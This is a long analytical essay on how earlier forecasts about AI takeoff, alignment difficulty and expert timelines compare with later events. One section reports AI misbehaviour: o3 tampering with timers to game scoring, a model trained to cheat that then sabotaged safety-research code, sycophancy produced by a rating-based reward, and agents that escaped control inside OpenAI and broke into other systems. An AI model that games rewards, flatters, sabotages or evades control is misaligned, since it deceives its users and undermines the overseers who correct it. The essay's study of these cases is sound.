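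Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely, but conceded that a slow one "cannot be excluded" (quoted in Brundage, *Superintelligence review*).

These definitions make the book hard to refute. A three-year climb from human-level AI to superintelligence would count as moderate, and Bostrom starts measuring only at human level, so the gradual improvement of weaker systems since 2019 is little evidence for or against his view. The scenario that readers remember, in which one project quickly pulls ahead of all the others and dominates, has held up less well, since several companies have so far stayed close together.

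### The research MIRI chose

In the mid-2010s MIRI's researchers mostly did mathematics about idealized agents. One of their subjects was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including the trillionth digit of π. A real machine that hasn't calculated that digit ought to give each possible value a probability of about 10%. In 2016 MIRI published a method for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time, but it was far too slow to use.

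Another subject was decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the textbook advice is to betray. But a program playing against an exact copy of itself will make the same choice as the copy, so both do better if they cooperate. Such cases could matter for software that people can copy and inspect. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), published eight months before GPT-1 came out, lists new write-ups on two more puzzles of this kind, the doomsday argument and the smoking lesion.

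This research suggests an AI made of separate parts: a model of the world, a goal, and a procedure that picks whichever action best serves the goal. In a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, explained the danger of such a machine using the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. The score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The broom can also never be certain that the cauldron is full, so it will keep fetching water as long as another bucket raises the probability, even from 99.9% to 99.99%, and it floods the room.

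Nobody builds language models this way. Their developers can't point to where the goal is stored, if there is one. MIRI's theorems have had little visible use in training or controlling these systems.

MIRI's researchers could fairly answer that they were not simply forecasting. They thought nobody could make a powerful AI safe if its makers had found it by trial and error, so they looked for a kind that people could understand. On this view, the arrival of opaque networks is the outcome they hoped to avoid. They did consider machine-learning systems, and published a second agenda about them in 2016. But their main research would help only if they finished it in time and AI developers then used it, and neither has happened.

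### Useful products before human-level AI

Companies released language models in stages. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, and put ChatGPT on the web for free in 2022. People found uses for each of these long before any model could do everything a person can.

This surprised many people in the community. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a LessWrong contributor recalls that early discussions of AI risk devoted a whole step to whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. The contributor knew of nobody who had stressed that companies might gradually roll out helpful tools, connect them to the internet for profit, and develop a hard-to-reverse habit of releasing new models.

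Kaj Sotala, who had worked with MIRI, replied that he had. In 2015 he and Roman Yampolskiy wrote that businesses would have financial reasons to keep deploying better narrow systems until one of them became an AGI. In 2018 he drew a diagram of several ways an AI could get out. Escaping from a sealed computer was only one of them, and it didn't matter if the AI's owners released it. Another reader, who admired Sotala's work, had bought the book with the diagram and read a good part of it, but had never seen that chapter. Someone in the community had accurately forecast how companies would release AI, but even an interested member could easily miss the forecast.

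### Whether ChatGPT was a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about how people would react as AGI came closer. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. A student alone in the room reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that the main use of a fire alarm is to let people leave without looking foolish, and he predicted that there would never be such an alarm for AGI. Grace (2021) restates this as the claim that no development in AI will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable.

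Much of the essay is about why experts can't see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky argued that people who say AGI is decades away usually mean they don't know how to build it with today's tools, which would be just as true two years before somebody built it. He thought nobody outside the leading project could confidently predict the timing more than a year or two ahead. His argument applies to predictions of early dates as well as late ones, so the essay can't count as a successful forecast of short timelines.

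At a conference, he had asked a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a program has to work out what "it" means. Programs were getting 50% to 60% right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%. The panellist was right. The best score was still only about 70% in early 2019, although a program had reached 90% by the end of that year.

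Yudkowsky also reported a rule of thumb that one computer science graduate can do in a week whatever the whole field could barely do five years earlier. The rule held up well for GPT-2. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained an equivalent model in a day for $672.

The essay's predictions about public opinion were less accurate. Yudkowsky wrote that any general panic would be a coincidence "set off by a Hollywood movie" and "focused on relatively trivial dangers". The alarm of 2023 followed the release of a much improved AI system. That March, thousands of people, including prominent researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had expected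 the heads of major research groups to be writing articles against such worries right up to the end. LeCun, then at Meta, did argue against them, but several others had come to share them.

Yudkowsky was right that the signs would stay open to dispute. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell feared that the open letter would add to AI hype, and called Yudkowsky's new *Time* article "Extreme AI Doomerism". *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* says the fire alarm essay was wrong in at least one key respect, because ChatGPT made it much easier to ask for serious policies, but right that experts would not reach a clear consensus.

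Yudkowsky was not pessimistic enough in one respect. He allowed that a running AGI would be unmistakable, but people disagree about whether Chen, Belkin and colleagues are right that human-level AI has already arrived.

### Christiano on existing methods and gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano came closer than Bostrom or MIRI to describing what happened. In November 2016 he argued that researchers might build AGI by running known methods with enough computing power and a lot of tinkering, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI and gave it a chance of more than 10%. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years.

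Christiano's forecast of "more than 10%" deserves little credit, since it would have held up almost as well if the methods had failed. He deserves more for arguing that safety researchers should concentrate on the case where the methods succeeded, because they could start on it at once, whereas work on an unknown kind of AI had to wait or rely on guesses.

Christiano expected developers to train such a system mainly by reinforcement learning. He worried that rewards are easy to write for measurable things like profit but not for what people actually want. In 2017 he and others published a partial remedy, in which people compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which one they would prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. Developers later used this method to turn raw language models into assistants. Christiano had earlier said that nobody had a way to do this, and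 his own work helped provide one.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues for gradual takeoff on the grounds that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as a good one. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the most powerful ones exist. Christiano admitted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to this pattern.

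Yudkowsky had pointed to chimpanzees, which are close to humans in brain design but do no science. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas AI companies try to make every version of their product useful. He similarly argued that a weaker AI would also improve itself, only more slowly.

Christiano also offered a test, calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Even in this "slow" takeoff, the economy would grow faster than it ever has, and the takeoff would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

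Christiano's first claim has held up very well, as companies built and sold a long series of worse versions. His claim about their impact is less secure. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue, which is less than a thousandth of world output. If AI went from this level to doubling the economy in a single year, without four years of rapid growth first, Christiano would be wrong by his own definition, even though the products came out gradually.

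### Drexler on AI as services

In January 2019, one month before GPT-2, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that the AI risk community had been thinking too much about minds. Drexler proposed viewing AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, that would eventually include developing new AI. In his view, agents with their own goals would be only one possible product, and AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself.

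Drexler used machine translation as an example. A translation program can draw on broad knowledge and still do nothing but translate, and nobody has to write a formal definition of translation to build it. He also predicted that programs could learn what people approve of by reading news, fiction, law and philosophy. He credited this idea to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had remarked that most writing is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Drexler thought such a model of approval could help check the plans of more powerful systems.

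*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions.

Drexler checked the report against events in 2023, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought its overall model fitted quite well but that language models had diverged "far from anything I'd anticipated". On models of human approval he wrote, "This has happened". His main mistake was to expect specialized systems for specialized services, when one general model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complicated to be worth building. He also conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that a language model could play the part of a dangerous agent if prompted to.

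Drexler's forecasts were more accurate than most for 2019 to 2023, but they have been less accurate since. Companies have put a great deal of effort into general agents, for which he had seen no compelling use.

### Barnett's argument about human values

The sharpest dispute about the older writings is over whether language models have made part of the safety problem easier. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that they have, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He separated two problems:

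1. Write down or build a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person.
2. Get a powerful AI to act on that function.

Barnett says that MIRI's writers thought both were hard. But GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what its users mean. People can ask it whether an outcome is good and read its answer, which makes it more useful than an AI that knows the answer but may lie or stay silent. He concludes that the first problem turned out easier than MIRI suggested. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand them.

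Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had answered similar arguments by saying that the difficulty was always getting an AI to care about human values. Soares recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

Bostrom and MIRI clearly wrote that an AI could understand what its programmers meant and still not pursue it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy and which implants electrodes in their brains. He writes that it may well understand that its programmers meant something else, but that it will pursue the goal it has. MIRI's research agenda similarly compares the AI to humans, who use contraceptives even though they know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction.

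But the same texts support Barnett's point about specification. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the 2017 talk, he first blames the flood on Mickey's objective leaving out other things Mickey cares about, and he says the critical work is designing a process that learns values *and* connecting it properly to the machine's decisions. The agenda does suggest that an AI could learn values from examples, much as programs learn to recognize cats. MIRI therefore foresaw the general kind of solution, but it doesn't seem to have expected that learning to predict text would produce a fairly good version with almost no extra work.

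They were also wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a commenter who had remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would be so good with language before it could match people at science in general. Barnett guesses that this mistake is part of why MIRI's writers thought it would be so hard to specify an AI's objectives. If machines learned to understand language only just before they became superhuman, nobody would have time to use that understanding to make them safer.

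One could reasonably object to Barnett that a judge as good as an ordinary person may not be good enough, because a powerful system that searches for whatever the judge rates most highly will tend to find the cases where the judge is mistaken. Barnett replies that MIRI's own essays did not set a higher standard. In one from 2007, a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and a machine grants the wish literally by throwing her out. Any ordinary person could have judged that outcome wrong. Barnett is right about that essay, but the objection could still be correct about future systems.

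### Agents that exploit their rewards

Barnett wrote before developers began training language models heavily on tasks with automatic scoring. Results since then look more like the older warnings. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the timer so that any program would appear fast. It cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could usually see how the scoring worked, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set of ordinary software tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

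This is good evidence for MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and doing it. It also shows the specification problem again, because the developers still had to write a score for each training task, and the scores left things out, as Mickey's did. Learned approval has a similar weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users too much, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

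An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 fits the old picture of AI as an idealized maximizer less well. Researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training. The model then misbehaved in other ways, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour went away. An idealized maximizer would behave the same whatever anybody called its actions. This model seems to have learned from human text to associate cheating with being a bad character.

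The old discussions of sealed computers also look less dated since July 2026, when agents that had got loose inside OpenAI carried out break-ins. Bostrom had argued that more access and resources would help a machine achieve almost any goal. The break-ins fit that argument, but they don't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, since an agent that was only trying to finish an assigned task might do the same.

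## What surveys of AI researchers predicted

Few AI researchers published forecasts in the 2010s, so surveys are the best record of what mainstream experts expected. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the main series of surveys, which went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Respondents in 2016 forecast the next several years fairly well. Forecasts in later surveys were worse, and respondents' dates for human-level AI changed abruptly after ChatGPT appeared.

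### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They mainly asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which would exist once unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 10% chance after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had reported a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050, but they asked about machines that could do most human professions, which is an easier target.

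The predicted date depended heavily on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every task that well, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should nearly match, but the average probability for occupations reached 50% only after 122 years. Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Most respondents seem to have had no settled view of the date. Forecasts also varied by region, with people whose first degree was from Asia expecting HLMI in 30 years and those whose first degree was from North America expecting it in 74, but seniority and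 citations made no clear difference.

The researchers surveyed also doubted the kind of fast takeoff that Yudkowsky had described. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI.

Respondents also made forecasts about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics contest, and others could later score these forecasts. A random group of at least 24 respondents considered each milestone. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose, reach it in less than a year. The respondents expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years.

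### Nine milestones expected, ten reached

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research group, checked these forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (February 2023). He used the median answers of the respondents who had named years. A laboratory might take a year to reach a feasible milestone, so he compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years with what had happened after six and a half. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then and judged that ten had happened, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

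To calculate a Brier score, he also needed a probability for each milestone, and he rounded down to the nearest one the researchers had given. For example, they gave AI a 10% chance of writing good code for simple algorithms within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so he used 10%. AI did learn to write such code, so the milestone scored (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Folding laundry had a 50% chance, and AI didn't meet that milestone, so it scored 0.25.

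Two versions of Levermore's report are online with the same date, one giving an overall score of 0.21 and the other 0.19. The 0.21 figure is the better one to use, because it matches the count of ten reached milestones that both versions give. The version with 0.21 includes his judgement of all 32 milestones, and their scores average 0.2125. He doesn't explain the difference between the versions, but a single milestone could easily account for it. Six of the ten milestones that happened had forecasts of only 10%. If he had judged one of these six as not reached, its score would have dropped from 0.81 to 0.01 and the average to 0.1875, which rounds to 0.19.

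Levermore then tested whether the researchers had been too cautious or too bold overall. He scored their forecasts again with all the waiting times multiplied by 1.5, so that a milestone they expected in four years moved to six, and again with the original times divided by 1.5. The later dates scored 0.26 or 0.27 and the earlier ones between 0.26 and 0.29, as the figures differ slightly within and between the two versions. All of these scores are worse than the real forecasts' score. If mainstream researchers had been much too pessimistic in 2016, moving every date earlier should have improved the score.

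The margin is narrow, however. Applying his rounding rule to his table gives about 0.25 for the earlier dates. The comparison also rests on only 32 milestones, many of them related. The real score is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance would have scored 0.215. Nobody in 2016 could have known to choose 31%, though. The researchers judged the overall pace well but were not especially good at judging which milestones would come first. Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics.

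Even if the surveyed researchers had predicted every milestone correctly, that would be little evidence that their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are right. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

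### The same questions in 2022

Scott Alexander wrote about the surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023. He joked that the only people who saw the AI revolution coming were the 352 researchers Grace had surveyed. By his count, the median forecast was too early for six of the 2016 milestones and too late for six, which showed no consistent bias. Only one miss fell outside the range that respondents were 90% sure of. They had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it still hadn't when Alexander wrote.

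He thought less of the researchers after looking at the second survey. For that survey, Grace asked mostly different people the same questions in the summer of 2022 and got 738 replies.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
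| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |

In June 2023, Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. The count is one-sided partly because the earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did, which is stronger evidence of a bias towards slow progress.

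Some of these milestones had been met before the survey. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, as the 2016 respondents had predicted, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so read the question as harder than it was. That explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT met a few months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

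Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a length of time that sounds reasonable. Someone who thinks six years sounds right for a fairly hard task will forecast 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The forecast for the typical milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, half the shift that this habit would produce. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that the forecasts for 15 had moved later since 2016. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have done well partly by luck, because "five to ten years" happened to be a good answer that year.

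### How vague milestones affect the count

The judges often disagreed about whether AI had reached a milestone. Levermore thought in February 2023 that AI could not yet write a good history essay, while Alexander, a few months later, thought it could. Alexander's own tables differ on two milestones, transcribing speech as well as a person and reconstructing a scene from video. He marks both as reached when scoring the 2016 forecasts but as not reached when scoring the 2022 forecasts.

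In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues used a much stricter standard, counting only milestones that somebody had publicly achieved by January 2022. They found two, while the 2016 respondents had expected about four. By this standard the respondents look slightly too optimistic, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One of the two milestones was beating human performance on a set of Atari games, which they credited to a DeepMind program in 2020, but Levermore and Alexander both still considered it unmet in 2023. A single disputed milestone can change the Brier score by 0.025, so small differences between groups of forecasters on questions like these would mean little.

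### The revised dates for human-level AI

Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in 2019, between the first two in Grace's series. They set an easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.

| Survey | Replies in the analysis | Even chance of human-level AI | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
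| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved for six years. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 people who had answered in 2016, and their date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but there was no sign that GPT-2, released in 2019, had made them expect HLMI sooner. Then, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The date for all occupations becoming automatable moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

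Forecasters who expect to lower an estimate next year should lower it now, so a sudden fall suggests that the news surprised them. By 2022 it shouldn't have surprised them so much, because GPT-3 and OpenAI's scaling curves had been public for two years. Amodei and Gwern had already concluded from such results that larger models would keep improving, but the typical conference author apparently had not. On this point, there is good evidence that the mainstream reacted slowly.

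The fall doesn't prove that 2060 was wrong, because machines that can do every task, including wiring a house, do not yet exist. People close to the AI risk community also revised their dates. Alexander notes that in 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median for a similar target to 2040, from the 2052 she had given in 2020.

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the series still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Since June 2025, a separate project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has collected regular forecasts from a standing group of experts.

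### Mathematics came decades early

The largest known errors are in mathematics. The Putnam competition is a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to match its best entrants in 2051, and gave only a 10% chance of this happening by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The median forecast in the 2022 survey was much closer, at 2027.

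The 2023 respondents may have been about as far off on a harder question. In an earlier version of the 2023 results, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the median forecast was that AI would take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, about three years after the survey.

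The same respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045, 22 years after the survey. AI has since proved theorems that would interest the best journals. But the milestone, as Grace and colleagues worded it in 2016, also requires AI to choose the theorems and to prove them routinely and on its own, so it is debatable whether AI has reached it.

These examples are easy to remember because they are striking, but the robotics forecasts erred in the other direction. The 2016 respondents had expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever tasks take longest. A researcher could have predicted progress in mathematics decades too late and still be right, or even too optimistic, about HLMI. But a researcher who had expected mathematics to be among the last tasks machines would master was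 wrong about how AI would develop, much as Moravec was.

### Who answered, and who asked

Grace's surveys had response rates of 21% in 2016, about 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Grace and her colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the topic vague in their invitations and, in 2023, by offering $50 for a reply. In 2016 they compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't responded. The non-respondents had been in the field longer (11.1 years versus 8.6) and had more citations, but neither was related to when respondents expected HLMI. In 2023 people with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply. They also expected HLMI sooner, so the published date may be slightly too late.

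The series also has close ties to the AI risk community. In 2016 Grace and two of her co-authors worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. They thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work, and their funders included Open Philanthropy. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of such connections to effective altruism. Grace replied that she could do little to prevent that complaint short of denouncing the movement, and said she had written about the counterarguments to AI risk.

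The critics focused mainly on the answers about extinction, whose median has been at least 5% in every survey. AI Impacts answers that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. It accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject. This defence doesn't directly address the HLMI dates. If people who worry about AI also expect HLMI sooner, and were more likely to reply, then the true mainstream date was even later than 2061. In that case, the ties would make the mainstream look more foresighted than it was.

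### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of its own community. About 76% of the 475 respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes this as a judgment about large language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

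People who doubt that AGI is close often cite the figure. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* lists it among signs that the movement has been too optimistic about AI's abilities. One reader replied that researchers who call something "unlikely" may still give it more than a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify work on the risks. Another pointed out that people mean very different probabilities by words like that.

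The 76% figure can't be scored as a forecast, because the question had no deadline and the answers weren't probabilities. The question was also about a method, so someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI within five years could still answer "very unlikely". It is also unclear what would count as scaling "current approaches", because the reinforcement learning that developers have added since late 2024 uses more compute but also changes the method.

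The sample is another reason for caution. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia rather than at the companies that build the largest models, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could also skip topics, and only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% figure may be based on fewer than 475 people.

The survey is still good evidence of what part of the field believed in early 2025. In the section on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning explicit logic and rules instead of learned networks. Language models have since become far better at reasoning, and less than half of the techniques they use are symbolic.

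## Critics who dismissed AI risk, and what they said about AI progress

Survey averages don't show why people answered as they did, but well-known critics of AI risk usually gave their reasons. Doubting that AI will be dangerous is different from doubting that it will improve much, and people who cite these critics as proof that experts missed the AI boom tend to confuse the two. Kurzweil, for example, expected human-level AI by 2029 and mostly welcomed it, while some of the people who worried most in the 2010s thought it was a long way off.

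### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng dismissed AI risk while leading major deep learning projects. In 2012 he directed a Google project in which a neural network running on 16,000 processors learned to recognize cats from 10 million YouTube videos, according to strategy+business' *An Advocate of Deep Learning*. He then became chief scientist at Baidu. The abstract of his March 2015 keynote, published by insideHPC (2015), states that deep learning systems "scale well by absorbing huge amounts of data" and credits graphics chips with making this possible. Its next sentence mentions "evil killer robots" as an example of the hype. Ng (2016) used nearly the same words for a research conference in *Deep Learning*, four years before OpenAI published its scaling curves.

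Andrew Ng several times compared the fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, quotes a longer version from 2015, in which Ng conceded that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future". Ng repeated the comparison in San Francisco in March 2016, the day after AlphaGo first beat Lee Sedol. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng didn't mind other people starting committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one. In the same talk, Ng predicted that deep learning would spread to farming and medical imaging and would "replace jobs in the next couple of years". He suggested afterwards that the government might pay people to study.

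Ng, who dismissed AI risk, was right about the technology but overestimated how quickly it would affect jobs. Ten years later, Todd still found no large effect on employment.

Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars is also partly about timing, because nobody lives there yet. He told his 2016 audience that robots weren't even close to being intelligent enough to worry about. In a 2017 interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, he said he saw no clear path to sentient AI, which might take hundreds or thousands of years. So he expected fast progress on useful tasks and very slow progress towards anything dangerous. The second prediction is hard to score because he tied it to sentience, and a machine could do harm without being sentient. For example, the agents that got loose inside OpenAI in July 2026 broke into other companies' systems, whether or not they were sentient.

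### Etzioni's question to the AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had thought about AI safety earlier than most of his colleagues. The LessWrong post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* notes that he co-wrote a 1994 paper on its long-term challenges. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long records in the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it.

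AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows who replied:

- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell, one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", did consider it a threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the top researchers who answered Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. They pointed out that Etzioni's results could also have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".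 They also argued that a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve attention now, as climate change does.

In his response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still thought that claims about risk should rest on data, and wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

Events so far provide little evidence about how accurate the fellows' answers were. None of them chose "in the next 10 years", and by March 2026 no machine was much smarter than the best people in practically every field. The next cut-off is March 2041. The answers also can't be given a Brier score, because they don't show what probability each fellow had in mind. A fellow who saw a 45% chance of superintelligence within 25 years could reasonably have chosen "more than 25 years", and so could one who saw a 1% chance, though the two ought to feel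 very differently about the risk.

### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Etzioni did something more useful and listed the events that would change his mind. His article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with a LessWrong writer's objections, named four "canaries" that would warn of human-level AI:

1. A program formulates its own learning problems.
2. Cars drive themselves as well as people do.
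3. An AI doctor interviews patients and copes with complications.
4. An AI holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He thought AI was decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old. To show how little AI understood, he gave Amazon's Alexa a Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous "it", and Alexa had no answer. But Alexa was a poor choice for this test, because researchers at his own institute had reported the 90% score on such sentences in 2019, though they suspected the score overstated what the program understood.

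In October 2020, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, Etzioni said that GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old can. As long as the warning signs had not appeared, he thought, the danger was "decades, maybe even centuries out". He said he would start a proper Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored at least 700 out of 800 on both the verbal and math sections.

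The condition for Etzioni's fourth canary was met when ChatGPT came out, or soon after. The condition for the first has been at least partly met, given Bregman's report that AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in August 2026. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but no car can drive everywhere a person can, and no AI does a doctor's whole job. The LessWrong critic did not forecast much better than Etzioni, having agreed with him that AI probably wouldn't formulate its own learning problems within ten years.

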